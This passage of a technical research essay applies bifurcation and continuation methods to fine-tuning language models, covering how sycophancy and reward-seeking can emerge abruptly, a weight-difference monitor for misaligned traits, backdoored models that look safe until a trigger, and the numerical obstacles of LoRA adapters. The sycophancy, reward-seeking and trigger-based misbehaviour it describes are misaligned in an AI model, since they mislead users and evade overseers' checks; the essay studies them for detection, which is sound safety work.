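where p is the share of answers with the trait, and ω₁ and ω₀ are the average factors for answers with and without it. The product p(1−p) is tiny when the trait is rare and largest when half the answers have it. A trait under constant pressure will therefore look sudden. Suppose it starts in one answer out of 10,000 and each update multiplies its odds by 1.1. It reaches 10% after about 74 updates and 90% after about 120. For the first 20 updates, a test with 400 answers would most likely find no example. Yet the log-odds rise in a straight line from the start, and nothing special happens at any update.

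The equation also implies that if p is zero, it stays zero, so selection cannot produce a trait that no answer has. A goal can spread this way only if the model already acts on it occasionally, or if learning from other answers makes that possible.

Soubki and colleagues found that sums of the estimated changes closely followed the measured traits. For 15 internal features of a small Qwen model, the correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.98. Because the equation is true by definition and ω can be computed only after the update, this result is a check on their sampling, not a test of a theory, and they describe the equation as accounting rather than a forecast.

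Their experiment on sycophancy comes closest to a bifurcation diagram. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint from the user in each prompt. The reward depended only on the correct answer, and the setting they varied was how often the hint was right. After 100 updates, they measured how far a wrong hint could change the model's answer:

| Hints correct in training | Effect of a wrong hint at the end |
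|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | Near zero |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model follows almost every hint |

The behavior changes from one extreme to the other somewhere between 25% and 50%, which looks like a threshold in the training data. A simple explanation is that training favors whichever of two strategies is rewarded more often. Following the hint earns a reward with probability q, the accuracy of the hints, and working out the answer earns one with probability a, the model's own accuracy.

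For example, suppose a is 0.4, the model starts by following half the hints, and each update adds 0.5 × (q − a) to the log-odds of following them. After 20 updates, the model follows 18% of hints if q = 0.25 and 73% if q = 0.5. After 100 updates, it follows 0.06% and 99.3%. This percentage rises gradually with q at first, then more steeply as training continues, until the rise resembles a jump at q = 0.4. In the limit of infinite training, it becomes a true jump, and the two strategies exchange stability there.

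Within each run of this example, however, the log-odds change at a constant rate, so a sharp boundary between training settings is compatible with smooth growth during training. Soubki and colleagues did not test settings between 25% and 50%. A real model's accuracy also changes as it learns arithmetic, which would shift the boundary during the run.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post, finds a boundary of the same kind for reward-seeking in a mathematical toy model. Whether reward-seeking dominates after training depends on how likely the model was to reason about reward before training and on how diverse the training is. The less likely that reasoning was, the more diversity is needed for reward-seeking to dominate, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot of the two quantities. The toy model does not establish that a language model has this boundary, but if real training followed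 such a law, a developer could look for the boundary by doing separate runs with different numbers of training environments.

### Watching the weights for a trait

All of these readouts depend on prompts that bring out the trait. Researchers have also proposed monitoring the weights themselves. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a trait on a narrow set of questions and another copy to show its opposite, and subtract the weights of the second from those of the first:

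w = θ₊ − θ₋.

The subtraction removes most of what the two copies share, such as the format of the answers, and leaves a direction w associated with the trait. To check another fine-tuned model, they compute the cosine between w and the change in that model's weights. Two random directions in a space of ten million weights typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.0003, so even a small cosine can be meaningful if harmless fine-tuning doesn't produce the same value.

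In early experiments with a direction for "evil" behavior, this cosine distinguished control models from models trained on data that cause emergent misalignment, with a few exceptions and without using any examples of misaligned answers. This fits the earlier finding that models misaligned by different narrow tasks change in similar directions. The cosine would be especially useful for models like Saxena's, which appear safe until a prompt contains the trigger, but the experiments did not test such models.

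Rao and colleagues' negative result does not count against this method. Their cosine test compares the adapter's path with itself to detect a turn in any direction, while this method compares the change in the weights with a fixed direction whose meaning is known.

The cosine is better for detecting a trait than for predicting when it will appear. Suppose training changes the weights by t × (0.6, 0.8) as t runs from 0 to 1, and let w be (1, 0). The cosine between the change and w is 0.6 from the first step to the last, while the distance moved along w is 0.6t. If the behavior appears at a distance of 0.3, it appears at t = 0.5. A developer would have a warning from the beginning, but would need to know the critical distance from earlier runs to predict the step.

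That distance along w is also convenient to track during continuation. It is continuous, can be computed without sampling answers, and has the same gradient everywhere (w divided by its length), so its rate of change along a solution branch follows directly from the branch's tangent. These properties do not establish that it predicts behavior. The published comparisons used the weights before and after fine-tuning, so they do not show how far ahead of the first misaligned answers the signal rises. The method is also limited to traits that someone has thought of and can demonstrate in a small fine-tuned model, which may exclude the new goals developers most want to know about.

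## What prevents continuation at the scale of a language model?

Continuation requires that the solutions at each λ be isolated and that a solver can find them accurately. Fine-tuning a language model does not meet either condition by default, but using a small LoRA adapter makes both easier to meet.

### Flat directions in an adapter

In a LoRA adapter of rank r, the trainable product is BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. Even at rank 1, multiplying B by a nonzero constant and dividing A by the same constant leaves the model unchanged.

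Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, illustrate this with the smallest possible adapter, which has one number in each factor:

L(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)².

Every point with xy = 1 is a minimum. At (1, 1), the curvature is 2 in the direction (1, 1) and zero in the direction (1, −1), which is tangent to the curve of minima. At (2, ½), the model computes the same function, but the larger curvature is 4.25.

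In a rank-r adapter, replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged for any invertible r × r matrix R. This gives r² flat directions for each adapted matrix. A rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 131,072 parameters, of which 256 are redundant. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the adapter's true dimension as r(m + n − r) for an m × n matrix. In *Balanced LoRA*, Castin, Nadjahi and colleagues (2026) prove for a one-layer linear network that the Hessian at a perfect fit has exactly r² zero eigenvalues.

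These zeros make it hard to detect the one that would mark a transition, and they also break the algorithm. The symmetry holds at every λ, so F_λ has no component along a flat direction. Keller's condition then implies that the bordered matrix, which normally lets pseudo-arclength continuation get past a fold, is singular at every point of the branch. The test that distinguishes folds from branch points also fails, because it would report a branch point everywhere.

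One remedy is to choose a single representative from each family of equivalent adapters. Castin and colleagues adjust the factors after each training step so that BᵀB = AAᵀ (in the notation used here), without changing their product. In the small example this sets x = y = s, up to a sign, and the loss becomes ½(s² − 1)², which has curvature 4 at s = 1. At higher ranks the condition still allows rotations, so r(r − 1)/2 flat directions remain, or 120 of the 256 at rank 16. *W2T* (2026) instead uses the singular value decomposition of the product, which leaves only the signs ambiguous unless two singular values are equal, as happens if they cross along the branch.

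Another remedy is weight decay. Adding ½α(x² + y²) to the small example with α = 0.01 moves the solution to x = y with xy = 0.99 and gives the flat direction a curvature of 0.02. Weight decay still leaves the rotations flat, since they don't change the sum of squares. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) mentions a penalty with random weights, which would break this symmetry as well. But any such penalty changes the loss, and in *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* the strength of the penalty affected where the bifurcation occurred. A developer should therefore repeat the calculation with a different α. *FRoD* (2025) adds a small constant to the Hessian rather than to the loss. This keeps the solutions where they are but, like the damping in influence functions, can blur a fold.

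The third remedy is to project the symmetry out. Li and colleagues split each update into a part that moves between equivalent adapters and a part that changes the product. Removing the first part requires solving a Sylvester equation, which they consider computationally demanding for ordinary training. The equation has only r² unknowns per adapted matrix, though, so solving it should take little computation compared with the rest of continuation. The developer can then leave the loss unchanged and look for a zero eigenvalue among the remaining directions.

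Surplus parameters can create flat directions beyond those that known symmetries produce. A small adapter trained on many examples should have fewer of them, and weight decay can add curvature along those that remain.

### The zero adapter is a bad place to start

Standard LoRA training starts with one factor at zero and the other random, so the adapted model initially equals the original. While the first factor is zero, changing the random one has no effect on the model. For a rank-1 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this makes 4,096 directions flat instead of one.

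Setting both factors to zero is worse, because the gradient for each factor is multiplied by the other factor. Both gradients are then zero, so this starting point is stationary at every λ, whatever the training data. A program that started there could return the unchanged model at every step, just as the earlier calculation kept returning the upright rod.

Suppose the target product in the small example is λ instead of 1, and x = y = s. The gradient is 2s(s² − λ), so a pitchfork occurs at λ = 0, with new solutions at s = ±√λ. But the product s² equals λ along the new branches, so it changes smoothly. The branch point comes from writing the adapter as two factors and doesn't correspond to any sudden change in the model. To avoid it, the developer can start from an adapter that already has a nonzero effect at λ = 0.

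### Training often stops before the gradient vanishes

Fine-tuning usually stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the weights have settled. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) measured the gradient over the full training data. With good optimizers, the gradient shrank in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and in BERT, a small language model. It hardly shrank in GPT-2 and grew in a classifier trained on ImageNet, although training was still making progress in both.

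Stopping training early can create false signs of a bifurcation. In the small example, the direction that is flat at (1, 1) has curvature −0.10 if training stops at (1.05, 1.05) and +0.10 if it stops at (0.95, 0.95). Someone watching for an eigenvalue to cross zero could mistake this change of sign for a transition.

Sometimes the loss has no finite minimum to reach. When a model can fit every training answer, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the logits grow. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) reports another way for this to happen in small networks. The output weights of two neurons grow without limit in opposite directions while their input weights become equal. The loss falls so slowly that the network appears to have reached a flat minimum. A penalty on large weights can restore a finite solution.

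The penalty can also remove the solution. If rescaling some weights does not change the output, as with weights just before a normalization layer, weight decay shrinks them towards zero and the rest of the loss does not counteract it. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that the resulting loss has no stationary point where those weights are nonzero. An adapter largely avoids this problem because the large matrix it modifies is frozen and does not decay.

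Root-finding can fail even when a solution exists. Newton's method looks for a step p that satisfies Hp = −g, where g is the gradient. If g lies entirely in flat directions of the Hessian, no step can reduce it to first order. Frye and colleagues call such a point gradient-flat. In a simplified version of their example, the loss is

x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x.

The function's only minimum is at x = −3. At x = 1.41, the curvature is zero but the gradient is 3.3. The gradient is larger at nearby points on both sides, so a solver that accepts only steps that shrink the gradient can get stuck there.

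In one experiment, researchers ran a version of Newton's method 100 times on a small network that had learned to reproduce tiny images of digits. Only 14 runs reached a likely stationary point, and 28 ended in a gradient-flat region. In 99 runs, at least half of the gradient lay in flat directions at some stage. One run that got stuck had a smaller gradient than any seen in ordinary training of the same network, so a small gradient alone is poor evidence of a solution.

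This matters most just past a fold. In the earlier cubic example, the minimum vanishes at λ = 0.385, but at λ = 0.4 the gradient where it used to be is only 0.015, and the curvature is zero. A program that accepts any point where the gradient is below 5% of its value at θ = −1 would continue to report a minimum up to λ = 0.405. With a cutoff of 0.1%, the error in λ would be less than 0.001. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses this cutoff on small networks, but the GPT-2 result suggests that large models may not reach it.

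Frye and colleagues' own test is safer. It solves for the Newton step as well as possible and measures how much of the gradient the step leaves uncorrected, which is almost none near an ordinary solution and almost all in a gradient-flat region. They also note that continuation methods are not necessarily attracted to such regions. Starting each calculation close to a known solution may help avoid them.

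### Noise in the equation and in the readout

Each random batch of data gives a different gradient, even at the same weights. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) notes that the weights of networks trained on such batches often oscillate indefinitely. Sampling the model's answers also adds noise to the measurement of its behavior.

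Noise is especially harmful when a program estimates derivatives from differences. If each evaluation has an error of about 0.001, dividing the difference between two evaluations by a step of 10⁻⁸ gives an error of about 100,000 in the derivative, while a step of 0.1 gives an error of about 0.01. *Newton-Krylov Methods for Computing Steady States of Particle Timesteppers via Optimal Transport* (Vandecasteele, Karris and colleagues, 2025) found that the best step for noisy particle simulations was between 0.01 and 0.1. Its main remedy was to follow the smooth distribution of the particles rather than individual particles. Similarly, a developer can use the probability of a refusal instead of counting sampled refusals. Using the same examples and random numbers in both evaluations also cancels much of the noise.

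For a small adapter, a developer can remove the noise from the equation entirely by using every training example in every step. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that about 500 training samples were enough for a stable estimate of the Hessian in LoRA fine-tuning. The solution then depends on those examples, so the developer needs to repeat the calculation with a different sample.

### Treating training as a black box

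If full batches are too expensive, the developer can follow the readout instead of the weights. *Adaptive stochastic continuation with a modified lifting procedure applied to complex systems* describes how to do this when only a noisy simulator is available. Applied to fine-tuning, with the refusal probability X as the quantity to follow, the method would work like this:

1. Predict the next pair (λ, X) by extending a line through the last two points.
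2. Choose 10 to 50 nearby pairs on a line at right angles to the prediction.
3. For each pair, construct several models whose refusal probability is X. This is called lifting.
4. Train each model for a short time at that λ.
5. Measure the average refusal probability again and subtract X. This is the drift.
6. Fit a straight line to the drifts. The next point on the branch is where the fitted drift is zero.

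Suppose for simplicity that all the pairs have the same λ. Models that start with refusal probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 drift by 0.06, 0.02, −0.02 and −0.06. A line through these points crosses zero drift at 0.55, so that is the steady refusal probability.

Near a bifurcation the drift becomes slower, so the line gets flatter and noise shifts the crossing further. The program then trains for longer. In a simulated magnet, runs of 10 time steps gave a line with a slope of 0.09 and an error of 0.021 in the crossing, while runs of 496 time steps gave a slope of 0.93 and an error of 0.004. That calculation used 39 copies of the magnet at each of 20 points, or 780 simulations for a single point on the branch. That many short training runs would be feasible for a tiny adapter but not for a full language model.

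Lifting is the weakest step, because many different models have the same refusal probability. The method assumes the other differences between them disappear quickly during training. The magnet simulations worked better when each new state was a modified version of the previous one than when it was random. In fine-tuning, the developer could interpolate between the last two saved adapters until the refusal probability has the required value. But if two models with the same refusal probability drift in opposite directions, that probability isn't enough to predict how it will change.

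A developer can also treat a fixed number of training steps as a single map from old weights to new ones. *Active search for Bifurcations* (2024) detects a fold in such a map by looking for an eigenvalue of 1, which for gradient descent is equivalent to a zero eigenvalue of the Hessian.

*Data-driven continuation of patterns and their bifurcations* (Zhao, Maffa and Sandstede, 2025) traces boundaries between kinds of behavior without solving for steady states. The method varies two parameters and compares the distributions of simulation outcomes at pairs of nearby settings. The boundary lies where the distributions differ most, and an arclength method follows it. The paper also applies this to a stochastic model of how zebrafish get their stripes. In fine-tuning, the method could trace a boundary in the plane of data mixture and learning rate. However, because every simulation starts afresh,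 it would not find unstable solutions or detect hysteresis directly.

### The size of the Hessian

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take up about 200 million terabytes at four bytes each. An adapter with 10,000 parameters has a Hessian with 10⁸ entries, which would take up 0.4 gigabytes at the same precision.

Fortunately, most calculations need only the product of the Hessian with a vector v. This product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

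Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) used this formula on models with up to 100 billion parameters. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and 160 texts of 1,024 tokens each, one product took 12.4 seconds on one GPU and 2.2 seconds on eight. Software can also differentiate the gradient exactly, which takes roughly three times as much computation as the gradient itself, according to *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026).

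Numerical precision limits how small a curvature the formula can detect. Granziol and Juarev estimate typical errors of about 10⁻⁵ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻² with bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. A search for an eigenvalue near zero should therefore use 32-bit numbers.

The conjugate gradient method solves Hp = −g with one such product per iteration. The number of iterations depends on the ratio of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. In the worst case, reducing the error by 99% takes about 27 iterations for a ratio of 100 and about 265 for a ratio of 10,000. A single small eigenvalue often adds only a few iterations, but the many near-zero eigenvalues of a large network can push the count toward the worst case. Past a fold, the Hessian also has a negative eigenvalue, which can make the method break down. Frye and colleagues used a related solver, MINRES-QLP, which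 allows negative and near-zero eigenvalues.

If one point on the branch takes four linear solves of 50 iterations each, it needs 200 products. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, that would take about seven minutes, so 100 points would take about 12 hours.

An adapter makes the Hessian small enough to store, but each Hessian-vector product still requires passes through the whole model. Computing the full Hessian of a 10,000-parameter adapter would take 10,000 products, or about six hours at the same speed, so it is worth doing at only a few points.

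The Lanczos algorithm finds the largest and smallest eigenvalues from far fewer products. In Granziol and Juarev's tests, it added less than 2% to the time the products themselves took. But an eigenvalue about to cross zero may be hard to pick out among many others close to zero. Rounding errors can also make Lanczos report the same eigenvalue more than once, which would make any count of them unreliable. Making the vectors orthogonal again at each step reduces this problem.

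Approximations that take less computation are risky for continuation. Many treat the Hessian as separate blocks, ignoring interactions between layers, and Granziol and Juarev found that this can produce errors as large as the quantity being estimated.

### Corners and the choice of λ

Activation functions with corners, such as ReLU, can leave a loss with no point where the gradient is zero. For example, the slope of |θ| jumps from −1 to 1 at its minimum. *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024) describes a ReLU regression in which the loss never rose and eventually stopped changing, but the weights kept oscillating. The simplest remedy is to choose a model with smooth activations, such as one from the Llama or Qwen families.

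The choice of λ is harder to get right, because a transition may be visible when one setting varies and absent when another does. In the broken pitchfork from earlier, θ³ − λθ − q = 0, sweeping q produces a hysteresis loop if λ is positive but not if it is negative. If q stands for the data mixture and λ for some other training setting, a developer who swept only the mixture could conclude that the behavior changes smoothly and miss a jump that occurs under slightly different conditions. Testing every combination of ten values for each of five settings would take 100,000 runs. It is more practical to vary the setting the developer has to decide on, repeat the sweep at one or two values of another setting, and, if a fold appears, follow it as both settings change.

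### What a small run would involve

A first experiment could use a harmless version of refusal, such as declining to answer questions about gardening. The old data would be 250 gardening questions with polite refusals, and the new data would be the same questions with ordinary answers. λ would be the weight of the new data in the loss. At λ = 0 the adapter has already learned to refuse, so the calculation avoids the zero adapter.

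In this design, if the loss sums over all the tokens of each answer and the adapter can represent any refusal probability, the best model refuses each question with probability 1 − λ. Refusals should therefore decline linearly as λ increases. Weight decay and the adapter's limited capacity may make this decline nonlinear, but a jump would need another explanation. A second readout could use questions about farming, which appear in neither set, to test how far the refusals spread.

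A model with about 0.6 billion parameters would be large enough to answer such questions. Rank-1 adapters on a few of its matrices would give roughly 10,000 trainable parameters and one known flat direction per matrix. Training would use 32-bit numbers, light weight decay and all 500 examples at every step. The sweep would raise λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and then lower it again, starting each step from the previous solution.

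| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Sweeps up and down from three different starting adapters | 123 |
| One sweep up and down with twice as much training at each λ | 41 |
| One sweep up and down with different weight decay | 41 |
| Control sweep in which the "new" data also contain refusals | 41 |
| Fresh training at 11 values of λ, three times each | 33 |
| Total | 279 |

The control should show almost no change in refusals, so any gap between its upward and downward curves would come from the training procedure. The longer sweep would show whether a gap in the main experiment is only a lag. The fresh runs would show which solution training reaches without history.

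Granziol and Juarev's timings imply that one gradient takes about 1.9 seconds on a single GPU if each example has 100 tokens. With 1,000 steps per run, and twice as many in the longer sweep, the runs in the table would take about 170 GPU-hours, or a week on one GPU. Before starting them, the developer should test the continuation program on the cubic example, where the folds are known.

If the sweeps show a gap that longer training doesn't remove, the developer can next run pseudo-arclength continuation from the last solution before the jump. Forty points with 200 Hessian-vector products each would take another eight or nine hours. At a fold, λ should reverse direction as a Hessian eigenvalue outside the known flat directions passes through zero. Past the fold, the calculation should find a saddle between the two kinds of model. The developer could then make two copies of the adapter, move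 them slightly to opposite sides of the saddle, and resume training both at the same λ. One copy should end up refusing gardening questions much more often than the other.
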